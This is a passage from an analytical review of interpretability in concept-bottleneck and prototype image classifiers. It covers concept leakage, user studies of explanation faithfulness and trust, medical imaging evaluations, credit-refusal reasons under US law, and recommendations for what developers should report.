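To test whether leakage has to make a model worse by the usual measures, he trained classifiers on the standard bird photographs with an incomplete list. He randomly kept 7 of the 28 groups of concepts, such as wing colour, which left 22 yes-or-no concepts for 200 species. One model had only these concepts, and its final layer learned from their true values. The other had 500 additional activations that training did not tie to any concept. Both had a linear final layer. For the larger model, he added a third term to the training objective:

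total loss = class error + λ₁ × concept error + λ₂ × class error with every concept set to its true value.

For the last term, the final layer receives the true concepts C together with the free activations R. The lowest error it can reach for the class Y, measured as entropy, is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

The data determine H(Y | C), the uncertainty about Y that remains given the concepts. So training can reduce this error only by making R more informative about what the concepts don't capture about Y. If the concepts leave 2 bits of uncertainty about the species and R supplies 1.5 of them, 0.5 bits remain. This assumes that the final layer can represent the true probabilities and that setting a concept doesn't change R.

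For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga also listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model and counted how many appeared on both lists.

| Model | Species accuracy | Concept AUC | Top-five inputs shared with the concept-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 concepts only | 47.6% | 93.9% | 4.45 (between two training runs) |
| 22 concepts and 500 free activations, with the new term | 73.3% | 93.7% | 4.31 |
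| 22 concepts and 500 free activations, without the new term | – | – | 2.01 |

The larger model was almost 26 points more accurate than the concept-only model, recognised the concepts about equally well, and gave its largest weights to nearly the same ones. It also responded well to corrections, and after several it was more accurate than the concept-only model with every concept corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why anyone who calls the concept-only model interpretable should not call the larger one interpretable too.

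He found similar benefits with other concept lists and images, but they depended on where the model stored the extra information. In a test on animals with only 9 of 85 concepts, some models had no free activations and stored the extra information in the concept scores. These models were at first more accurate than the concept-only model, but they lost accuracy as he corrected their scores, because each correction overwrote some of that information.

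### What his measures leave out

The shared weights show that the two models rank the concepts similarly, but not how much the 500 free activations contribute, since hundreds of small contributions can outweigh five large ones. The difference in accuracy gives a better idea of their contribution. If holding the free activations constant reduced the larger model's accuracy from 73.3% to the concept-only model's 47.6% or lower, at least 25.7% of its predictions would have to change.

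Another of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments casts doubt on corrections as a measure of interpretability. He trained an ordinary network without the concept error, but set 22 of its neurons to the true concept values during training, as if they were concept scores. The trained network responded to corrections, and those neurons predicted their concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%. He presents this as evidence of how strong the new training term is. But if an otherwise opaque network can respond to corrections, then responding to them doesn't show that people can read the model.

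### Lost inference value

Critics also say that leakage reduces a model's inference value, which is how much of its reasoning a user can reconstruct from the concept scores. Espinosa Zarlenga answers that this is unavoidable when the list of concepts is incomplete, because even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions with such a list.

That answer is mistaken because explaining a prediction is different from explaining why a bird belongs to its species. An incomplete list of concepts can't explain the species, but it can fully explain how the model reached its prediction, even a wrong one, if the final layer receives only those concepts. A user of the concept-only model would see more mistakes but could trace each one to the concept scores. In the larger model, a mistake may come from the 500 activations, where the user can't trace it.

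This also supplies the testable definition that Espinosa Zarlenga asks for. A model is interpretable in this sense if the displayed concept values determine its prediction. Two photographs with the same displayed values but different predicted species would show that it isn't. A model that rounds its scores and has no side channel can't produce such a pair. His concept-only model lacks that guarantee because it passes unrounded scores to the final layer, but the free activations give the larger model many more ways to fail. His complaint is fair against vague claims about leakage, but not against this one, because it can be tested.

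Partial explanations can still be useful if the display labels them as partial. For example, "Black wings and a hooked beak, plus unnamed evidence that supplied half the lead" is informative. Without the last part, the user would reasonably conclude that the classifier used only the wings and beak.

### Shortcuts and shifts in the data

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may help a model learn shortcuts, but sets this aside as a general problem of deep networks. It is a general problem, but a concept bottleneck is attractive partly because it restricts what can reach the prediction, and adding 500 free activations removes most of that restriction.

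His training term also rewards good and bad evidence alike. If rulers appear mostly beside malignant moles in the training photographs, a ruler reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis just as a medical sign missing from the concept list would, so training to raise I(Y; R | C) rewards the model for storing either. There is a similar risk that the model memorises images. He tried to prevent this on a collection with 717 types of scene and only about 20 images of each by randomly switching off free activations during training, at a rate of 75%.

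The two designs differ most clearly when the data shift. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner whose images confuse the encoder. If a doctor corrects every concept in a model without leakage, the prediction no longer depends on the image. The correction works as long as the concepts still indicate the same diseases. In a model with free activations, part of the prediction still comes from the unfamiliar scan, and the doctor can't correct that part. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that leakage can severely reduce the benefit of corrections when the data shift, and he doesn't try to rebut this concern.

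A correction can itself give the final layer an unfamiliar combination of concepts and free activations. Verghese and colleagues, who include Espinosa Zarlenga, suspect that the resulting harm is a sign of shortcuts in the final layer. They simulated correcting five known concepts in all 120 possible orders. Without special training, 84% of the orders increased the average error at some stage. As with the birds, missing concepts made the problem worse. Leakage therefore tends to make corrections riskiest where the concept list is least complete, which is also where Espinosa Zarlenga thinks leakage is most needed. Special training can reduce the harm, but it doesn't make the free activations readable.

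His practical point still holds despite these replies. Someone who only wants to identify birds should probably take the model that is right 73% of the time over the one that is right 48%. But someone who has to justify each identification, or correct it under new conditions, has good reason to prefer a model without leakage or to extend the list of concepts.

### Claims that a component can defeat

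Lipton advises settling on a definition of interpretability. This suggests replacing "this model is interpretable" with narrower claims that a test can refute. An unreadable component then matters only if it defeats the claim someone relies on.

These claims can fail separately. In the penguin example, the list was incomplete, but the evidence shown was sufficient because two of the five prototypes were enough to guarantee the class. A complete list can also come with misplaced boxes.

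| Claim | Component failure that defeats it | What does not defeat it by itself |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation lists all the evidence that the final layer used. | A side channel adds unnamed evidence, a concept score carries extra information, or the display omits prototypes that add points. | An encoder that nobody can read |
| The evidence shown is enough to guarantee the class. | Hidden prototypes or a side channel could give another class more points. | A prototype with no clear meaning, if its exact score is shown |
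| The evidence lies where the picture shows it. | The encoder's vector depends on pixels outside the box, or the drawing procedure puts the box in the wrong place. | Hidden weights in the final layer |
| A user can predict the effect of a change to the image. | The encoder's measure of similarity differs from the user's, or a prototype responds to a property the user doesn't expect. | An unreadable encoder whose responses match the user's expectations in tests |
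| A user can correct the model by correcting its concepts. | A correction overwrites useful information hidden in a score, or leaves a side channel unchanged that no longer fits the corrected concepts. | A misplaced box on the photograph |

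## How people read these explanations, and when relying on them is justified

Radiologists and birdwatchers decide whether to accept a prediction by looking at the patches or the concept scores, without testing whether the explanation is faithful. Several studies have measured how well people make that decision.

### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 950 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Most participants knew little about machine learning. The studies covered ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two heat-map methods, GradCAM and BagNet. BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small regions of the image.

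In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw four possible predictions for the same photograph, each with an explanation, and picked the prediction they thought was correct. Kim and colleagues hid the species names so participants could not rely on knowledge of birds. The table gives the results for bird photographs.

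| Method | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct species picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

The last column covers only photographs that the model classified correctly, so for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree it doesn't show whether people can find the right species when the model is wrong. Guessing would score 25%.

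A convincing explanation is only weak evidence that a prediction is correct. Suppose a ProtoPNet classifies 80% of photographs correctly. At the acceptance rates in the table, the predictions people accept would be right 84.5% of the time, and the ones they reject would be right 70% of the time. A user who overruled the network whenever its explanation was unconvincing would therefore usually be overruling a correct prediction.

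Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar each prototype was to its matching patch. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the network's scores was close to zero (0.06). For ProtoPNet, it was negative in both tasks (−0.25 and −0.52) but not statistically significant. The reported p-values are consistent with a comparison of about ten items, and with so few, only a correlation stronger than about 0.63 would be significant. The ProtoPNet result is therefore too imprecise to show much.

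Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as autonomous driving.

### Readable prototypes, poor matches

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object to several features of HIVE. It tested only two prototype networks, on one set of images. Participants had to give fine-grained ratings, which are unreliable when people disagree about what each point on the scale means. The rectangles used to mark patches can include parts of the picture that the network didn't match. HIVE also hid the similarity scores and grouped the prototypes by class, so participants didn't see the evidence in the form the network uses.

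Davoodi and colleagues tested six prototype networks on birds, cars, and a set of cats, dogs and their relatives. They outlined the most active area of each similarity map instead of drawing a rectangle. Participants, again from Mechanical Turk, first had to pass a qualification test. There were three experiments:

- To judge the prototypes, participants saw two at a time and chose the better one, both or neither. A good patch had to show a relevant part of the animal or car and nothing else.
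- To judge the matches, they saw two pairs, each with a prototype and the patch it matched, and chose the pair or pairs whose patches showed similar things.
- To judge the decision, they saw a photograph's ten strongest prototypes, with class numbers and relative scores, and guessed which class the network had predicted.

| Network | Prototype acceptable | Match acceptable | Network's prediction guessed |
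|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

No network had even half of its matches accepted, including TesNet, whose prototypes were almost all acceptable. A clear picture of a beak doesn't help much if the network matches it to something else. Davoodi and colleagues point out that a patch only needs to be closer to the right class's prototype than to any other, so the two don't have to look alike. On the cats and dogs, a TesNet with one prototype for each of the seven classes was about 88% accurate, although its prototypes hardly resembled the patches they matched.

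The prototype experiment probably makes some networks look more readable than they are. Participants judged one patch per prototype, so they couldn't notice when the same prototype matched something different, such as a wing, in another photograph. ProtoTree did very well in this experiment, although its prototypes are highly inconsistent by automatic measures.

The last column also makes the explanations look better than they are. Davoodi and colleagues kept only photographs for which the ten strongest prototypes gave the same class as the full network. For ProtoPool on birds, that was true of only 12% of predictions, and using 100 of its 202 prototypes reproduced only 39% of them. Participants could also see each prototype's class number and score, so they could guess the prediction by counting class numbers without looking at the pictures. The 96% for ProtoPNet shows that people can follow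 the final sum, which was already readable.

### Confirmation bias

Kim and colleagues attribute people's acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a claim and overlook evidence against it. A prototype display encourages this by placing two patches side by side and presenting them as a match, so the reader looks for something they have in common. Two patches of bird nearly always share a colour, a texture or a curved outline. The display also leaves out the patches that the network rated as less similar, some of which might look just as convincing. Elhadri and colleagues add that rectangular patches increase the risk because each one can contain several things, any of which could be the reason for the match.

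HIVE doesn't prove that the explanations caused the bias. It had no comparison group without explanations, because such a group would have had nothing to judge with the species names hidden. Some participants may tend to say yes whatever they are shown. For ProtoPNet, the 50 participants accepted 53.6% of wrong predictions, which is too close to half to show a clear tendency given how much they varied. Davoodi and colleagues' participants, who could answer "none", rejected about six in ten of ProtoPNet's matches. People seem to be more critical when they have to compare matches and have an easy way to reject them.

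Users' approval would not be evidence of faithfulness even if the users were unbiased, because it depends only on the pictures. Users would approve the same pair of bird heads equally often whether the network matched the heads by plumage or by traces of JPEG compression.

A study can measure how easily people approve matches by mixing the network's real matches with randomly paired patches of the same body part. If participants approved 60% of the real matches and 55% of the random ones, most of the approval would have nothing to do with the network. A larger difference would show that the real matches look alike to people, but the network might still have matched them for another reason.

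### Warranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trust as a person's belief that a model will keep a particular "contract", where the person accepts the risk that it won't. The contract might be "diagnoses this disease correctly" or "ignores rulers in the photograph". A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract.

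Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. If a doctor trusts a model because its screen looks professional, her trust is unwarranted even if the model is accurate, because she would have trusted a bad model with the same screen.

Under this definition, researchers can test whether trust is warranted by measuring how much people trust the model, changing its actual ability to keep the contract, and measuring their trust again. Suppose 80% of doctors believe that a skin-lesion classifier ignores rulers, and researchers replace it with one that relies on rulers but has the same kind of display. If 78% still believe the classifier ignores rulers, almost none of their trust was warranted, whereas a drop to 30% would mean that most of it was. Participants also need something at stake. The people in HIVE lost little by accepting a wrong bird identification, so by this definition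 the studies measured belief in predictions more than trust.

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust requires the user to understand how the model actually reasons and to judge that reasoning good. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's record, such as its accuracy on test cases like those it will be used on.

An unreadable component limits intrinsic trust, because nobody can compare that part of the reasoning with good practice, but it doesn't rule out extrinsic trust. A hospital can justifiably rely on a network's diagnoses if the network did well on scans from patients and machines similar to its own. However, a record of correct diagnoses justifies trust only in the diagnoses. Trusting the displayed reasons requires separate evidence that they are faithful.

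### Four ways to misread an explanation

Suppose a classifier grades arthritis from knee X-rays. Bone spurs are a genuine sign of the disease, but the hospital that supplied the training data also put a label in the corner of some X-rays, mostly for severe cases. A radiologist sees the patch that supposedly raised the grade.

| Explanation | Patch shown | What raised the grade | Radiologist's likely mistake |
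|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful and convincing | Bone spur | Bone spur | She takes a true account of the model as proof that the grade is right. |
| Faithful but unconvincing | Unfamiliar bone texture | The same texture | She rejects a useful sign because she doesn't know it. |
| Unfaithful but convincing | Bone spur | Corner label | She relies on medical evidence that the model didn't use. |
| Unfaithful and unconvincing | Corner label | Bone spur | She rejects a sound model, or has someone repair the wrong part. |

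A grade can be wrong even when its explanation is faithful and convincing. For example, the model may have given the spur too much weight when the patient's joint space is normal. The explanation helps the clinician only if she then checks the X-ray for other signs.

A faithful but unconvincing explanation can be the most useful kind. If it shows that the model graded an image using a label in the corner, the user is right to distrust the grade. An unfamiliar texture is harder to judge because it could be a real clinical sign or reflect a flaw in the training data, and only tests on other patients can show which. Users may not wait for those tests. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) studied clinicians using a system that didn't involve images. They learned from disagreeing with the AI only when its reasons were clinically plausible,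 and otherwise dismissed new insights as artefacts of the algorithm.

Explanations that are convincing but unfaithful do the most damage, because each correct grade strengthens the reader's false belief about how the model works. At a hospital that doesn't use the label, the grades may be wrong even though the explanations still show the same kind of patch.

If the explanation is both unfaithful and unconvincing, rejecting the model may still turn out well because the model has some other fault, but only by luck. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, distrust is warranted only if the model's inability to keep the contract causes the distrust.

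The radiologist sees the same bone spur whether or not the explanation is faithful. She can't tell which row of the table applies by looking harder at the patch, so someone has to test the model before she uses it.

### Medical images

A bad match between a prototype and an image patch is harder to spot in a medical scan than in a bird photograph. In a scan, both may be grey texture, and judging whether they show the same thing can be as hard as making the diagnosis. Elhadri and colleagues report that medical prototype networks learn many irrelevant prototypes and often highlight the wrong part of the image.

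A display that cuts its patches from the original scan could also show the radiologist details that the network never received. Many of these networks accept images of 224 × 224 pixels, while mammograms have millions of pixels. Shrinking a scan from 3,000 pixels across to 224 makes a mark ten pixels wide smaller than a single pixel.

In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), only one radiologist rated ProtoPNet's explanations for breast masses. She found them convincing for 89% of the masses that the network called malignant, but satisfactory for only 50% of those it called benign. She gave lower ratings when the network highlighted irrelevant regions or missed ones she would have looked at. Her ratings therefore measure the explanations' plausibility.

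The test in *Proto-Caps* is more informative because it also measured diagnoses. Six radiologists diagnosed lung nodules with help from a network that scores named attributes and shows a prototype for each. They saw the network's prediction alone, with attribute scores, or with both scores and prototypes. The explanations made the radiologists more accurate when the network was right, but tended to make a wrong diagnosis more likely when it was wrong. The radiologists said the explanations matched their own diagnostic criteria, which may be why they were persuasive in both cases. The test doesn't show that the explanations were unfaithful, since a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction can also persuade people.

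People can still accept a model's wrong predictions when they are shown how uncertain it is. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells after seeing the model's prediction and an uncertainty score. They agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses, so few that the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 58%. Explaining the uncertainty improved their confidence judgements when the model was right and certain, or wrong and uncertain. The study reports no such improvement for wrong predictions with low uncertainty, which are the hardest to catch.

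*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) tested 28 healthcare professionals on breast cancer cases. High confidence scores increased their trust in the AI but made them rely on it too much, so their diagnoses became less accurate. Similarity scores might have the same effect if doctors read them as confidence scores.

Named concepts may work better than heat maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* compares three studies of prostate MRI. In two of them, with ten participants each, heat maps got poor ratings or did not improve lesion detection. In the third, seven participants used interactive concept explanations, and their understanding, trust and scoring accuracy improved. But the studies differed in design, so the type of explanation may not be the only reason for the different results.

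Asking doctors whether they trust a model is a poor substitute for measuring what they do. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists questions from published studies such as "Do you trust the AI assistance?" But Gaube and colleagues found in 2021 that clinicians may say they are sceptical of AI advice and follow it anyway. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) recounts that finding and describes a possible remedy from another 2021 study, in which Buçinca and colleagues found that users often followed wrong suggestions unless the interface forced them to stop and think. A hospital could, for example, ask radiologists to record their own diagnosis before they see the network's.

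*GRAPE* (2026), which proposes a prototype classifier for chest X-rays, warns that the classifier's explanations may look clinically plausible without being faithful, and that similarity maps can anchor a doctor's judgement. For now, a doctor has better reason to rely on such a classifier's tested accuracy than on the image patches it presents as explanations. The patches can still suggest where to look, as long as the doctor would reach the same diagnosis from what she finds there.

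### Reasons for refusing credit

Someone who is refused a loan knows even less about the model than a radiologist does. US law therefore requires the lender to state the "principal reasons" for the refusal, a requirement that dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Lenders use tables of financial data rather than images, but the case shows how much a legal rule can determine what counts as a faithful explanation.

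Shanklin and colleagues find that the law settles some of what a lender must tell an applicant. According to the official interpretation, the reasons given must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not leave out a principal reason, but it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025 and changed other parts of the regulation in 2026, but these requirements remain.

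The law doesn't prescribe one method for choosing the reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure proposed by researchers at Wells Fargo, a US bank. It compares the refused applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference in risk score among factors such as credit history. To find each factor's share, it switches the factors from the reference values to the applicant's in every possible order and averages each factor's effect on the score. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

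The choice of reference can change the reasons. Suppose each missing year of credit history adds 0.2 to the risk score, and each percentage point of the credit limit in use adds 0.05. An applicant has three years of history and uses 60% of her limit.

| Reference | Its values | Added by credit history | Added by credit use | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely approved | 4 years, 35% | 0.2 | 1.25 | Credit use |
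| Strong applicant | 15 years, 30% | 2.4 | 1.5 | Credit history |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the legal setting favours a reference close to the approval threshold. The notice must explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, and one example method in the official interpretation uses applicants at or just above the passing score. Such a reference also shows her what she would need to change. The bank's procedure allows this choice, although its published illustration uses a stronger profile.

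The law doesn't specify how to handle factors that interact. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high credit use add 4 to the risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the record of the applicant's credit use is wrong, nothing in the notice prompts her to check it.

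Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone doesn't always work either. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, changing one alone has no effect, so neither seems to matter, as in the earlier example with the head and the wing. The law has no rule for choosing between the two rankings. Shanklin and colleagues also leave the questions of how to score each comparison and how to combine the results for future work.

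A leaking concept would be a problem under any of these methods. If a lender's model had a "credit history" score that also encoded the applicant's race, the lender could correctly name that score in the notice as the input with the largest effect without disclosing that it encoded race. This would seem to fail the requirement to describe the factors accurately. It would also defeat one purpose of the notices, to discourage discrimination by making lenders state the real basis for a refusal.

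### What a developer should report

A developer can make justified reliance easier by stating which contracts the model has passed tests for and which it hasn't. Nauta and Seifert organise the evaluation of prototype networks around the Co-12 properties, twelve qualities of explanations, each with a name beginning with "Co". The table adapts these properties to classifiers with unreadable components.

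| Property | What to report |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether the displayed patches, concepts and weights reflect what the model uses, including failed tests |
| Completeness | How much of the score comes from hidden prototypes or a side channel, and whether users can predict the model's output from the display |
| Consistency | How much the explanations change when training starts from different random values |
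| Continuity | How often compression, cropping or slight noise changes the explanation but not the class |
| Contrastivity | The evidence for the closest rival class, not only for the predicted one |
| Covariate complexity | Whether each prototype or concept stands for one thing |
| Compactness | The number of prototypes per prediction and in the whole model, with duplicates identified |
| Composition | Which form of display the developer tested, and against which alternatives |
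| Confidence | How often predictions with a stated probability are right, and what happens with unfamiliar images |
| Context | Who will use the model, and how those people performed with it on their real task |
| Coherence | How well the explanations fit experts' knowledge |
| Controllability | What happens to accuracy when users correct concepts or remove prototypes |

Nauta and Seifert would test correctness only for the pictures of the prototypes, which is too narrow for a model with leakage or a side channel. A developer should also score correctness and coherence separately, because an average would hide cases where a model scores high on coherence and low on correctness. Such a model produces the convincing but unfaithful explanations that mislead users most.

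Nauta and Seifert advise testers who remove patches to cover every patch that matches a prototype well, because a prototype for a car tyre will still match the other tyres if only one of four is hidden.

The context row is the hardest to fill. Elhadri and colleagues note that researchers consider expert evaluation on real tasks the best way to assess explanations but rarely do it because of the cost. A useful minimum would be to have the intended users work with and without the explanations on cases that include known model errors, and to report how often they accept a wrong prediction in each condition.
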